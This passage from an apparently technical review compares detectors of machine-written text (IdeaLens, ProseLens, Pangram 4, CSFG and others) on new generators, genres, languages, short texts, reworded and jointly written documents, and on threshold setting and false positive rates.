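Park and Kim attribute the failure to transition variance, which measures how much the similarity between neighbouring sentences varies. In this test it averaged 0.0011 for human texts, 0.0023 for Gemini's and 0.0008 for GPT-5's. CSFG was trained on text from generators whose variance was mostly above the human level, so it classifies text below that level as human.

Treating low variance as suspicious too would help only a little, because GPT-5's texts overlap heavily with human ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance $D$ measures this overlap. It is the largest gap, at any threshold, between the shares of the two groups that fall below it. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the best single threshold has an accuracy of

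$$\frac{1+D}{2}.$$

For Gemini $D$ is 0.65, which gives 82%. For GPT-5 it is 0.24, which gives 62%.

This overlap could also explain why, according to Park and Kim, adding GPT-5's texts to the training set improved detection but did not solve the problem. They give no figures for the improvement. A network trained on both kinds of generator has to treat both unusually high and unusually low variance as signs of machine writing, while human texts fall in between and many of them are in GPT-5's range.

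But variance may not be the whole reason. CSFG lost almost no accuracy without its deviation feature, so it relies mainly on other information. CoCo, which tracks named entities rather than transition variance, also did worst on GPT-5. Park and Kim could test their explanation by checking whether the GPT-5 texts that CSFG missed had lower variance than those it detected.

### Detectors that use descriptions

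The questionnaire detectors have not had a comparable test, because *StoryScope* and Madler used the same five models for training and testing. Training on four models and testing on the fifth would be an easy first step, since the answers already exist.

There is some reason to expect good results from such a test. In the space of answers, the average stories of the two most different models are 6.0 units apart, while the model closest to the human average is 6.2 units from it. A sixth model of the same generation would probably fall near the other five, but a later model might not.

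Rajendhran and colleagues ran the most informative test of this kind on IdeaLens, their outline-based detector. They kept the kind of writing the same and changed only the generator, giving 250 of the *StoryScope* prompts to four models released after IdeaLens's training data ended in June 2026. They also tested ProseLens, which they had trained on the same documents and labels but with the full text as input.

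| Story generator | IdeaLens | IdeaLens, lower threshold | ProseLens | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five older models | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 75% | 83% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 66% | 41% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 66% | 17% | 99% |

Rajendhran and colleagues set the lower threshold for creative writing alone. It raises the false positive rate on human stories from 0.1% to 0.7%, a small increase compared with the 12 to 15 points it gains on the new models.

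These results count against the idea that structure will remain useful for detecting machine-written text for longer than wording does, which Tian and colleagues expected and *StoryScope* also suggests. IdeaLens kept more of its accuracy than ProseLens on the two Claude models, but less on the two GPT models. Pangram 4, which judges wording, detected nearly all the machine-written texts. The age of a detector's training data may matter more than whether the detector uses structure or wording, and Rajendhran and colleagues expect to need text from newer generators in the training data to keep IdeaLens current.

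The event detector should avoid this problem because it needs no machine-written texts for training, but this remains unconfirmed without tests on newer models.

### Other kinds of writing

CSFG's false positive rate had been low, but it rose to 25% when Park and Kim tested it on BBC articles from XSum, a dataset made for summarization research. Their sample of 100 may include some machine-written texts, because they also report a miss rate. If all 100 were human-written, the true false positive rate is probably between 17% and 34%. If only half were, the lower end would be about 15%.

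Park and Kim suggest that edited news has a formulaic structure, with restatements at paragraph boundaries that resemble the bursts of similarity in machine-written text. They do not report the transition variance of the BBC articles, so this remains a guess. Lack of exposure to news cannot be the whole cause, because one of CSFG's four training benchmarks, MULTITuDE, consists of news. A tester should therefore include several sources for each genre. An editor who wants to use a detector on freelance submissions should first run it on a few hundred pre-2022 articles from the publication's own archive.

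IdeaLens performed better on human texts. At its standard threshold, it flagged 0.4% of 3,909 essays by people learning English, whose writing some older detectors often mistook for machine writing. Its highest false positive rate in any outside collection was 2.6%, on expert reviews of research proposals. ProseLens, Pangram 4 and another detector flagged between 2.2% and 3.2% of the same reviews, so a few of them may contain machine writing.

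Lower thresholds for particular formats are riskier. Those that helped with new story generators also raised the share of expert reviews flagged from 2.6% to 12.1%. Rajendhran and colleagues had set these thresholds using web pages, and expert reviews are a different kind of text even if they fall into the same broad format.

Results on peer reviews of scientific papers also show that a detector can miss more machine-written text in a new kind of writing without wrongly flagging more human-written text. In three collections, IdeaLens detected only 65% to 74% of machine-written reviews, while ProseLens detected at least 98%. Both were trained on the same web pages, so unfamiliar material alone does not explain IdeaLens's lower rate. A review takes much of its content from the paper it discusses, which may leave less room for the differences in ideas that IdeaLens uses.

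Some documents fit none of IdeaLens's eight formats. In repeated runs on 400 documents from three outside collections, the model that chooses the format rejected all eight formats 9.6% of the time. The standard procedure stops when this happens.

Genre seems to matter little within fiction. The macro-F1 of the *StoryScope* classifier ranged from 90.0 for mysteries to 96.2 for historical stories, and the differences among the six most common genres were not statistically significant. This was an easy test, since the training data covered the same range of genres.

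Moving from stories to another form takes far more work. For company blogs, Madler needed three runs of a language model to find 11 suitable groups of topics, and three more to propose 457 questions, of which 203 were kept. Answering the questions for every post took 148,500 model calls. Madler also had to search more than 15,000 company websites to find 268 with suitable posts from before ChatGPT. The good results on blogs therefore show that the method can be repeated for a new kind of writing with considerable work, but not that a detector fitted to one kind will work on another.

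### Other languages

A detector that relies on wording needs training examples in each language. IdeaLens doesn't, because the model that reads the document can outline it in English, whatever the document's language. Rajendhran and colleagues tested this on 10,160 human web pages in 24 languages, all from before 2022. For each page, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote a counterpart in the same language, given one line naming the document's type and subject.

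IdeaLens, trained only on English, caught 95.3% of the machine texts and flagged 0.1% of the human ones. ProseLens caught 82.5% and Pangram 4 caught 85.4%. The gap was widest in languages with little text on the web:

| Language | IdeaLens | ProseLens | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Chinese | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| Tamil | 96% | 67% | 69% |
| Yoruba | 88% | 37% | 3% |
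| Amharic | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Translating texts into English is a simpler remedy for detectors that work directly on the text. On a sample of about 1,200 machine texts, this raised ProseLens's detection rate from 75% to 98% and Pangram's from 79% to 100%. But Pangram also flagged 2.2% of the translated human pages, none of which it had flagged in the original language. IdeaLens's results hardly changed.

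In this test, one model wrote all the machine texts and also extracted the outlines. IdeaLens could do worse on Yoruba text from another generator, or with outlines from an extractor that reads Yoruba less well. A convincing test would use several generators and a different extractor, and report each language separately, since an average over 24 languages can hide a failure in one.

### Shorter texts

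Tian and colleagues cut their test documents to different lengths and extracted the events again. Each cell below gives the AUROC of latent perplexity, which scores the event sequence, and then the AUROC of curvature, Fast-DetectGPT's token-level score.

| Maximum tokens | Average number of events | Films | News | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16 | 0.83 / 0.57 | 0.84 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.61 |
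| 256 | 29 | 0.92 / 0.58 | 0.89 / 0.60 | 0.59 / 0.65 |
| 512 | 56 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.91 / 0.67 | 0.68 / 0.73 |
| 1,024 | 83 | 0.98 / 0.64 | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.73 |
| 2,048 | 84 | 0.98 / 0.65 | 0.91 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.73 |

Sixteen events are enough for a fairly good result on films and news, but are almost useless on scientific introductions. The figures level off after 1,024 tokens mainly because few documents are longer than that, as the number of events shows. As before, pooling the machine texts lowers the curvature results at every length.

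The experiment also tested only the first 128 tokens of synopses, so the results may differ for texts that are short to begin with. The opening of a synopsis introduces characters and a situation, whereas a complete story of 128 tokens has to reach an ending.

CSFG did very badly when Park and Kim tested it on documents under 500 characters, or roughly 80 words. The reported rates imply that each test had 83 human and 42 machine texts.

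| Generator in the test | Human texts flagged | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 71% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 60% |

The false positive rates are measured on human texts, so it is puzzling that they vary with the generator. Park and Kim attribute the lower rate in the GPT-5 test to GPT-5's low variance, but that can only affect texts that GPT-5 wrote. The three tests may have used different human texts, and those texts cannot all have come from the main test, in which CSFG flagged only about three human documents in total. The safest conclusion is that CSFG is unusable at this length, whatever its exact error rate.

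CSFG makes errors on short texts partly because it compares each similarity with the document's average. Four sentences form six pairs, so raising one similarity by 0.3 raises the average by 0.05. Twenty sentences form 190 pairs, and the same change raises the average by less than 0.002. The deviations are therefore much noisier in short texts. But noise alone does not explain why most of the errors label human writing as machine-written. Another possible cause is that CSFG measures the distance between sentences as a share of the text. Neighbouring sentences are 33% of the text apart in a four-sentence document and 5% apart in a twenty-sentence one, so short texts give the network values that were rare in its training data.

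IdeaLens's detection rate falls much less on short texts. Rajendhran and colleagues trained it on documents of at least 500 words, and on outside collections it caught 87.5% of machine texts below that length and 90.4% of longer ones. These averages compare different documents, however, and the results varied by collection. The detection rate was 77% for short texts and 98% for long ones in a collection of essays, news and reviews, but 92% for short texts and 66% for long ones in a collection of peer reviews. In a cleaner comparison using whole documents and excerpts from them, IdeaLens caught 96.5% of complete machine-written web pages and 91.4% of random 500-word excerpts, with about the same false positive rate.

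The length test in *StoryScope* checks whether the classifier recognises human stories because they are longer. Human stories in the test set had a median length of 4,973 words, compared with 3,355 for machine stories. The team drew a sample with equal numbers of human and machine stories and nearly equal medians. Macro-F1 was 93.2 on both the original set and this sample, but the comparison is not quite fair, because macro-F1 depends on the mix of classes and the original set had five machine stories for every human one. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of human and machine stories classified correctly, does not depend on that mix, and it also stayed at 93.2%.

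The classifier therefore does not depend on the difference in length. The macro-F1 was also 91.6 on the shortest third of the matched stories, but many of those are still thousands of words long. The test does not show that the questionnaire would work on a 300-word story, which may have no subplots or time jumps to ask about.

### Why length helps

Suppose a detector scores each segment of a document, and the average scores of human and machine segments differ by $d$ standard deviations. Averaging over $n$ independent segments leaves that difference unchanged but divides the random variation by $\sqrt{n}$. If the scores follow normal distributions,

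$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\Big(\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With $d=0.3$, a single segment gives an AUROC of 0.58, which is nearly useless. Twenty-five segments give 0.86. Even so, at a false positive rate of 1% the detector would catch only 20% of machine texts.

Segments of a real document are rarely independent. An author who writes one unusual paragraph will probably write another, so the second adds less evidence than the first. If every pair of segments has a correlation of $\rho$, the formula becomes

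$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\Big(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}\Big).$$

A correlation of only 0.1 lowers the AUROC for 25 segments from 0.86 to 0.72. At that correlation, adding more segments would never raise the AUROC above 0.75.

The event detector's results allow a rough check. The average number of events rises from 16 at 128 tokens to 56 at 512 tokens. If events were independent and equally informative, the AUROC on films should rise from 0.83 to 0.96, and Tian and colleagues measured 0.97. On news it should rise from 0.84 to 0.97, but it reached only 0.91, perhaps because later events in a news article largely repeat the evidence of earlier ones. On arXiv introductions, the same calculation gives 0.59, well below the measured 0.68. Introductions often open with general background, so their later parts may contain more useful events.

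### The upper bound on any detector

These calculations concern one kind of score. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit for every possible detector. It depends on the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ between the human and machine distributions over whole texts, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. At any threshold, the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most $\mathrm{TV}$. The area under the best curve this allows is

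$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le\frac{1}{2}+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

When the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.60 or catch more than 11% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%. Sadasivan and colleagues conclude that detection will approach random guessing as models write more like people.

The inequality holds for any two distributions, but the pessimistic conclusion also depends on the distance becoming small for texts of the length in question. The distance can stay large for longer texts. In the example above, it is 0.12 for one segment and 0.55 for 25 segments, so the upper bound rises from 0.61 to 0.90.

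Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) generalised this point in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They showed that if the distance for a single sample is above zero, the distance for a collection of independent samples approaches 1 as the collection grows. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows with $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$, so halving the distance for one sample quadruples the number needed. Their result describes the best possible detector, built with both distributions known, and assumes that all the samples come from the same source. It applies better to a series of posts from one account than to the sentences of one essay. They also extended the result to samples with limited dependence on one another, though this requires more samples.

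Without some limit on dependence, the guarantee disappears, which leaves only Schnell's weaker result that more text cannot make an ideal detector worse.

Pangram 4 caught at least 99% of the stories by each of the four new models and flagged almost none of the human ones, so the total variation distance between these human and machine stories must be close to 1. The bound therefore cannot explain why IdeaLens missed half of the Claude stories. Either the outlines leave out the evidence that Pangram uses, or IdeaLens has not learned to recognise the newer models' ideas.

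## Testing on reworded and jointly written text

If rewording leaves a text's structure intact, as Tian and colleagues expected, a structural score should still identify a machine-written text after someone has reworded it. The score should also stay low for a human draft that a model has reworded. Fewer researchers have tested this second case.

### Machine text after rewording

Tian and colleagues tested six sets of machine text, two of which were reworded versions of the revised set. They compared every set with the same human texts, so if the sets are equally large, the pooled AUROC is the average of the six sets' AUROCs. In that case, the pooled AUROC and those of the other four sets imply that the two reworded sets averaged about 0.99 on films, 0.96 on news and 0.86 on arXiv introductions. The revised set scored 0.99, 0.97 and 0.78 before rewording.

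Rewording therefore did not hide the machine texts, and it seems to have made the scientific ones easier to detect. One possible reason is that replacing a common trigger with a rare synonym raises latent perplexity. The same substitution would make a human draft look more machine-written.

The questionnaire detectors' scores also fell only slightly. *StoryScope* tested 278 of Gemini's stories after Gemini had edited them to remove typical faults of machine prose, such as clichés and redundant exposition. Macro-F1 fell from 95.5 to 93.9, or about nine more errors if the test included an equal number of human stories. Madler used the same editing method on all 1,450 machine-written test posts, with each of the five models editing its own posts. The structural classifier's macro-F1 fell from 97.0 to 96.1, and it missed 18 machine posts instead of 9.

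Neither test amounts to a complete rewording. After Madler's edits, 73% of the sequences of 13 consecutive words no longer appeared verbatim, but a single changed word can break 13 such sequences. If a share $q$ of the words changes at random, the share of sequences that stay intact is

$$(1-q)^{13},$$

which equals 27% when $q$ is only about 10%. Real edits come in clusters, so the models probably changed more words than that. Still, the classifier that used only style questions lost just one point too (88.1 to 87.1), so much of the style must have survived. Madler's main comparison also leaves out the ordinary text classifier that had scored 100 on the original posts. Without that figure, the test cannot show that structure survives rewording better than wording does.

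Rajendhran and colleagues did make that comparison, using seven collections that contain both ordinary and altered machine texts. The alterations range from misspellings to paraphrasing and "humanizing" (changing the text so that it passes as human-written).

| Detector | Ordinary machine texts caught | Altered machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| IdeaLens | 89.6% | 83.2% |
| ProseLens | 99.9% | 89.3% |
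| Pangram 4 | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| EditLens-3B | 95.7% | 53.1% |

IdeaLens's average loss of 6.4 points understates how much it is affected by altered text. The average includes a collection of peer reviews in which it caught 68% of the ordinary texts and 86% of the altered ones, but that comparison is between more than 9,000 reviews and a sample of 200. Without this collection, IdeaLens loses 10.5 points, ProseLens 12.3 and Pangram 4 only 2.5. With the same training data, outlines thus made detection slightly more robust than full texts did, but Pangram 4, the best detector of machine wording, was more robust than either.

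Some of the drops in IdeaLens's detection rate may be reasonable, because a paraphrasing program can change what a text says. With two such programs, the texts that IdeaLens still detected kept 84% and 81% of their original outline items, while those it missed kept only 34% and 21%. The largest drop fits this explanation less well. When a commercial humanizing tool altered essays and other texts, IdeaLens's detection rate fell from 90% to 58%, but the texts it detected kept only slightly more of their outlines than those it missed (44% against 37%).

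### When a model rewords human text

Park and Kim had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reword both human and machine texts, then ran CSFG, their sentence-graph detector, without retraining it. These are the results for machine texts that Claude had also written:

| Kind of rewording | Human texts flagged | Machine texts caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 88.2% | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| Imitation of a human journalist | 84.3% | 94.9% | 87.4% |
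| Translation into Chinese and back | 49.8% | 95.2% | 91.0% |

An accuracy of 90.6% seems incompatible with flagging 88% of human texts, but it is possible if the test contains few human texts. The published rates for paraphrases fit 51 human and 490 machine texts. CSFG would then have flagged 45 of the 51 human texts and missed 6 of the 490 machine texts, which gives an accuracy of

$$\frac{6+484}{541}=90.6\%.$$

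A detector that labeled every text "machine" would also get 490 of the 541 right. CSFG did worse than such a detector on the journalist imitations and only 0.4 points better on the translated texts. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, its accuracy on paraphrases would have been about 55%.

Park and Kim blame the false positives on the rewording, which they think imposes the model's sentence transitions on human text. Their explanation is plausible, since CSFG had flagged fewer than 1% of the unaltered human documents in an earlier test. CoCo, the detector that links named entities, flagged 85% of the paraphrased human texts. SeqXGPT, which uses no sentence graph, flagged only 10% of them, but it also caught only 68% of the machine texts.

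Park and Kim's explanation, if right, is evidence that structure at this level does not survive rewording. A paraphrase can keep the order of the argument and still change how similar each sentence is to the next. CSFG's score would then depend largely on who last wrote the sentences.

CSFG flagged 92% of the paraphrased human texts in the test with machine texts by Gemini, but only 37% in the test with GPT-5. According to the paper, Claude did all the rewording, so both rates should be close to the 88% in the first test. With about 50 human texts in each test, the gap between 88% and 37% is too large to be chance. The tests may have used different human texts or different rewriters.

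### Does reworded human text count as human?

The 45 flagged paraphrases are false positives only if a human text still counts as human-written after a model has rewritten every sentence. If it counts as machine-written, then all 541 documents in the test are machine-written, and CSFG correctly flagged 529 of them, or 97.8%.

The right label depends on what the detector is used for. A publisher that forbids machine-written prose would want the paraphrases flagged, but a teacher checking whether a student worked out an argument would not. *Beyond the Final Actor*, the paper that introduced the RACE detector, notes that academic policies often allow authors to have a model polish their text without disclosing it, but prohibit disguising machine text to evade detection. A test set should therefore record the source of the ideas and the source of the words separately.

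Rajendhran and colleagues label their test documents by the source of the ideas. In 12 evaluations, a model had either polished, translated or rewritten a person's text, or written a document from a person's detailed plan. On average, IdeaLens flagged 5.3% of these documents, while ProseLens flagged 49.3% and Pangram 4 flagged 56.2%. For example, when a model rewrote student essays but kept their content, IdeaLens flagged 2.6% and Pangram 4 flagged 94.3%.

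In another of these evaluations, a model edited each of 4,145 human drafts eight times in a row. IdeaLens flagged at most 0.6% of the documents at any stage. Pangram 4 flagged none of the original drafts but 48.5% of the final versions, in which almost every word came from the model.

The average of 5.3% is still about nine times IdeaLens's false positive rate on fully human texts, and the rate was higher for some kinds of editing. IdeaLens flagged 12% of polished peer reviews in one collection and 14% of the model-edited texts in another. Edits can change details as well as wording, so some of those texts may contain ideas from the model.

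A low flag rate on polished text also does not prove that a detector responds to ideas, because the detector may flag few documents of any kind. Binoculars, which uses only token probabilities, flagged 5.8% of the same kind of documents, almost as few as IdeaLens, but it caught only 40% of ordinary machine texts, compared with 91% for IdeaLens.

### Polished drafts and disguised machine text

RACE treats polished human drafts and disguised machine drafts as separate classes. Li, Sheng and colleagues based it on the idea that a text's creator determines its rhetorical structure, while a later editor mainly changes its language. They tested this by comparing how often each rhetorical relation occurs in different versions of the same text. The table shows the average cosine similarity.

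| | Human original | Machine-written version |
|---|---|---|
| Human draft polished by a model | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Humanized machine text | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Both kinds of edited text are closer to their creator's version, as the theory predicts. For polished drafts, though, the difference is only 0.03, and the similarities have standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.09, so the mix of relations would often be a poor guide to who wrote an individual draft.

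Wording also helps to distinguish these classes. A plain RoBERTa classifier, which receives no rhetorical relations, identified 68% of polished drafts and 71% of humanized texts at a 1% false positive rate for each class. In the stricter of RACE's two tests, most of RACE's small lead over RoBERTa came from the polished drafts. This gives the theory some support, because knowing the creator's structure should help most with those drafts.

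The humanized texts are a less complete test of the creator's influence. Rajendhran and colleagues, who used the same benchmark, classify the prose in these texts as machine-written because a program disguised it. RACE's results therefore do not show what happens when a person writes the whole text using a machine's ideas.

### Giving a model more and more of a human plan

People can also supply the ideas for a document without writing a draft. The earlier experiment in which GPT-5.6 models wrote from parts of a human plan comes from the IdeaShift dataset. Rajendhran and colleagues started with 237 human and 263 machine-written web documents and had the models write six new versions of each, using increasingly detailed prompts. The table shows the share of new versions that each detector flagged.

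| What the model received | IdeaLens, human source | IdeaLens, machine source | Pangram 4, human source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of document and subject | 94.9% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Also genre, audience and tone | 91.1% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Also the main theme | 86.1% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Also the order of the roles | 78.9% | 96.6% | 99.6% |
| The theme and the full outline | 23.6% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| The full outline, with nothing to be added | 6.8% | 98.5% | 92.4% |

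IdeaLens's flag rate fell only when the plan came from a human document. The machine sources serve as a control, because the rate would have fallen for them too if IdeaLens merely classified documents written from detailed prompts as human.

The prompts in the last two rows both contained the full outline, and the resulting documents kept 98% and 99% of its items. Only the last prompt told the model to add nothing, and the number of flagged documents fell from 56 to 16. A person who gives a model a complete plan may therefore still get a flagged document if the model adds details of its own.

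The design of the test helps explain the low rate in the last row. The prompt contained an outline in the form that IdeaLens uses, and after the model had written the document, an extractor turned it back into such an outline. If both steps worked well, IdeaLens received nearly the same outline as for the human original, which it had usually classified as human. The test thus shows that a model preserves a plan when writing it up. It is weaker evidence about ordinary collaboration, in which a person might supply three rough sentences instead of fifteen outline items.

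The result also holds in other languages. Gemini wrote 10,116 documents in 24 languages from complete outlines of human web pages. IdeaLens flagged 0.7% of them, while Pangram 4 flagged 61.9%.

A collection of peer reviews provides a more realistic test. IdeaLens gave reviews that a model wrote from a reviewer's notes an average machine probability of 68.5%. The average was 77.1% for reviews that a model wrote from the paper alone and 4.1% for human reviews that a model had polished. The 68.5% average could come from a mixture of very high and very low scores, so it does not show that IdeaLens gave each jointly written review an intermediate score.

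### People writing from a machine's plan

For the reverse case, Rajendhran and colleagues created TwiceTold, a set of 50 stories that people wrote from a machine's ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote stories of about 500 words, and the usual procedure reduced each one to a paraphrased outline. Seventeen computer science students and academics then wrote new stories from the outlines without seeing the originals. They worked in person, which made it harder to get help from a chatbot.

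| Detector | Machine originals flagged | Human-written versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| IdeaLens | 48 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| IdeaLens, given the full text | 50 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| ProseLens | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Pangram 4 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

IdeaLens flagged 68% of the human-written versions and Pangram 4 flagged 8%. With only 50 stories, the true rate for IdeaLens could plausibly be from 54% to 79%. Its sensitivity to the machine's ideas depends on reading an outline. When the same trained model read the stories themselves, it classified nearly all of them as human (second row).

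The writers kept 94% of the items in their outlines, but their stories averaged 837 words, and about a fifth of the items in the new outlines were the writers' own additions. The 16 stories that IdeaLens missed generally had new events or details about the fictional world, and 12 of them contained fantasy or other speculative elements. "Machine ideas in human prose" is therefore only an approximate label for these stories, and some of the misses may reflect a real human contribution.

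Some of the signal comes from names, which are part of a story's content but reveal little about how the story develops. GPT often calls its characters Mara and its towns Bellweather, and the writers received such names in the outlines. When Rajendhran and colleagues replaced the names with random common ones, IdeaLens's average machine probability fell from 79.8% to 69.4%.

A useful control would be to have the same 17 people write stories from their own ideas. IdeaLens rarely flags published fiction or essays by English learners, so it would probably flag few of these stories. Without the control, we can't rule out that some of the 34 flags were caused by how inexperienced writers handle a very short story.

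### Documents with human and machine passages

Joint writing can also leave human paragraphs next to machine-written ones. A single score for the whole document mixes the two. In the earlier example of the event detector, one synopsis had a latent perplexity of 32 and another had 100. If two passages with those scores and equal numbers of events formed one document, its latent perplexity would be about

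$$\sqrt{32\times100}\approx 57,$$

ignoring any effect of the first passage on the probabilities in the second. With human synopses averaging 35, a score of 57 could come from a half-human document or from an unusual human one.

Scoring each passage separately would help locate the machine-written parts, but each score would rest on less evidence. IdeaLens was also trained without mixed pages and learned only to choose between human and machine, so its score does not estimate how much of a document came from each.

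### Who chose the content, and who wrote the words

The average flag rates for IdeaLens and Pangram 4 show that the two detectors answer different questions:

| Source of the ideas | Source of the words | IdeaLens | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Human | Machine | 5.3% | 56.2% |
| Machine | Human | 68.0% | 8.0% |
| Machine | Machine | 91.1% | 97.3% |

IdeaLens mostly classifies text by the source of its ideas, while Pangram 4 relies mostly on the source of the words. Rajendhran and colleagues report that IdeaLens is 81.3% accurate when ideas and words have different sources, but this is the average of 94.7% for human ideas and 68.0% for machine ideas. The machine-idea figure comes from the 50 stories in TwiceTold, which therefore count as much in the average as all 12 evaluations of human ideas in machine prose.

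A detector that uses structure does not necessarily identify the source of the ideas. CSFG's verdicts depend mostly on the latest rewording. The event detector's verdicts should depend more on the content, although its triggers are still words. The same may be true of the questionnaire detectors, but their rewording tests altered only machine text, so they do not show how these detectors would classify a human draft that a model has polished.

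Using both kinds of detector could in principle separate all four cases. If Pangram 4 flags a document and IdeaLens does not, a model may have written up a person's ideas, or the document may be one of the roughly 9% of fully machine-written texts that IdeaLens misses. If these two kinds of document were equally common and the detectors' errors were independent, the first explanation would be right about 86% of the time.

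## Setting a threshold and deciding what a flag proves

A detector produces a score, and its user has to decide which scores count as a flag. The safest approach is to choose the share of human authors one is prepared to accuse wrongly, then set the threshold at a score that no more than that share of human texts exceed. This requires only human texts.

*Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) does this with conformal prediction, a general statistical method. Collect $n$ human texts of the kind the detector will judge, score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To keep the false positive rate at or below $\alpha$, use the score in position

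$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the threshold. With 999 texts and a target of 1%, $k$ is 990, so nine of the texts score above the threshold. A new human text of the same kind then has at most a 1% chance of scoring above it. With 99 texts, the threshold is the highest score in the set. With fewer than 99, no threshold can offer this guarantee, and for a target of 0.1% the minimum is 999.

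Those minimums are too small in practice, because the guarantee is an average over all the sets of texts one might have collected. With 99 texts, there is a 14% chance that the actual false positive rate exceeds 2%. With 999, the actual rate will probably lie between 0.5% and 1.7%. Rajendhran and colleagues set a threshold only where they expect at least 25 of their human texts to exceed it, which requires 2,500 texts for a rate of 1% and 25,000 for 0.1%. Even then, the actual rate typically differs from the target by about a fifth of the target.

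The guarantee also fails when the human texts differ from those used to set the threshold. With thresholds set to flag 1% of human-written web pages, IdeaLens flagged 4.8% of the human texts in DetectRL-X, a mixed collection of academic, news, fiction and web writing, and ProseLens flagged 11.3%. Pangram 4 flagged 3.3% of the same human texts, far more than it usually does, so some of them may not be purely human. A detector's published threshold can give a much higher false positive rate. At its own threshold, Fast-DetectGPT flagged an average of 23% of human texts across 19 collections.

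Some detectors also return intermediate verdicts, and the user has to decide whether to treat those as flags. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI". Counting GPTZero's "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts as well raised its false positive rate about tenfold.

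Checking a document passage by passage creates another source of false positives. If a document has 20 passages and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 18%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to limit the chance of a false flag across the whole document. The first divides the permitted error among the passages. If the limit for the document is 1%, each passage gets 0.05%, and setting the threshold requires at least 1,999 human-written documents. The second sets the threshold using the highest passage score in each human-written document, which requires only 99 documents for the same limit.

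### Checking the false positive rate

The texts used to check a threshold should be different from those used to set it. If the true false positive rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no false positives in $n$ independent human texts is $(1-r)^n$. For a rate of 1%, this chance falls below 5% at 299 texts, so 299 texts without a false positive support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. A claim that it is below 0.1% needs 2,995. If the test produces five false positives, the same claims need about 1,050 and 10,500 texts.

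Many published tests are smaller. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts. That result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 1.5%. In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, found that neither detector flagged any of 495 human passages, which lowers the limit to 0.6%. But the passages came from only 99 authors, five from each. If a detector tends to flag either all or none of an author's passages, the test amounts to 99 independent checks, and the limit rises to 3%.

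### How many flags are right

Suppose a publisher screens 10,000 texts, 5% of them machine-written. With its average detection rate of 91.1% and false positive rate of 0.6%, IdeaLens would correctly flag about 455 of the 500 machine texts and wrongly flag 57 of the 9,500 human ones. About 89% of its flags would be right. With the 80% detection rate and 25% false positive rate it had on BBC news, CSFG would correctly flag 400 texts and wrongly flag 2,375, so only 14% of its flags would be right.

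In general, if a share $\pi$ of the texts is machine-written, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

In practice, $\pi$ varies widely. Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reports that Pangram labelled 10 of 310 guest articles in three publications as at least 80% AI, or about 3%. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) studied financial analysts' reports from 2023 and 2024, and Pangram found some AI-generated text in 105 of 32,516, or 0.3%. If those 105 reports were fully machine-written, a detector with IdeaLens's rates would correctly flag about 96 reports and wrongly flag about 194. About two-thirds of its flags would be wrong, even though the same detector could work well for a publisher.

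For a single document, a flag multiplies the odds of machine authorship by $d/f$, which is about 152 for IdeaLens's rates and 3.2 for CSFG's. If the odds start at 1 to 19, a flag from IdeaLens raises them to about 8 to 1. A score far above the threshold is usually stronger evidence than one just above it, but the score is not the probability that a machine wrote the text. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* quotes Pangram's documentation as saying that even the confidence level attached to each verdict "is not a calibrated probability estimate".

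### Is a document-level detector the right choice?

Structural features are usually not the best way to decide who wrote the words. On the stories in *StoryScope*, a classifier that used narrative questions had a macro-F1 of 93.2. ModernBERT, a text classifier trained on the same stories, scored 99.9 while reading at most 512 tokens of each, less than a tenth of an average story. A classifier that used 144 simple measures of style scored 99.8. Binoculars, one of the detectors used without training, scored 55.9, not far above the 45 that a detector would get by calling every story machine-written.

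The trained classifiers had an advantage because their training data included stories by the same five models. Rajendhran and colleagues' 19 evaluations cover many sources, so they are a harder test. The last column below applies each detector's average rates to the publisher's 10,000 texts.

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProseLens | 98.9% | 0.7% | 88% |
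| Pangram 4 | 97.3% | 0.3% | 94% |
| IdeaLens | 91.1% | 0.6% | 89% |
| Binoculars | 40.3% | 1.0% | 68% |
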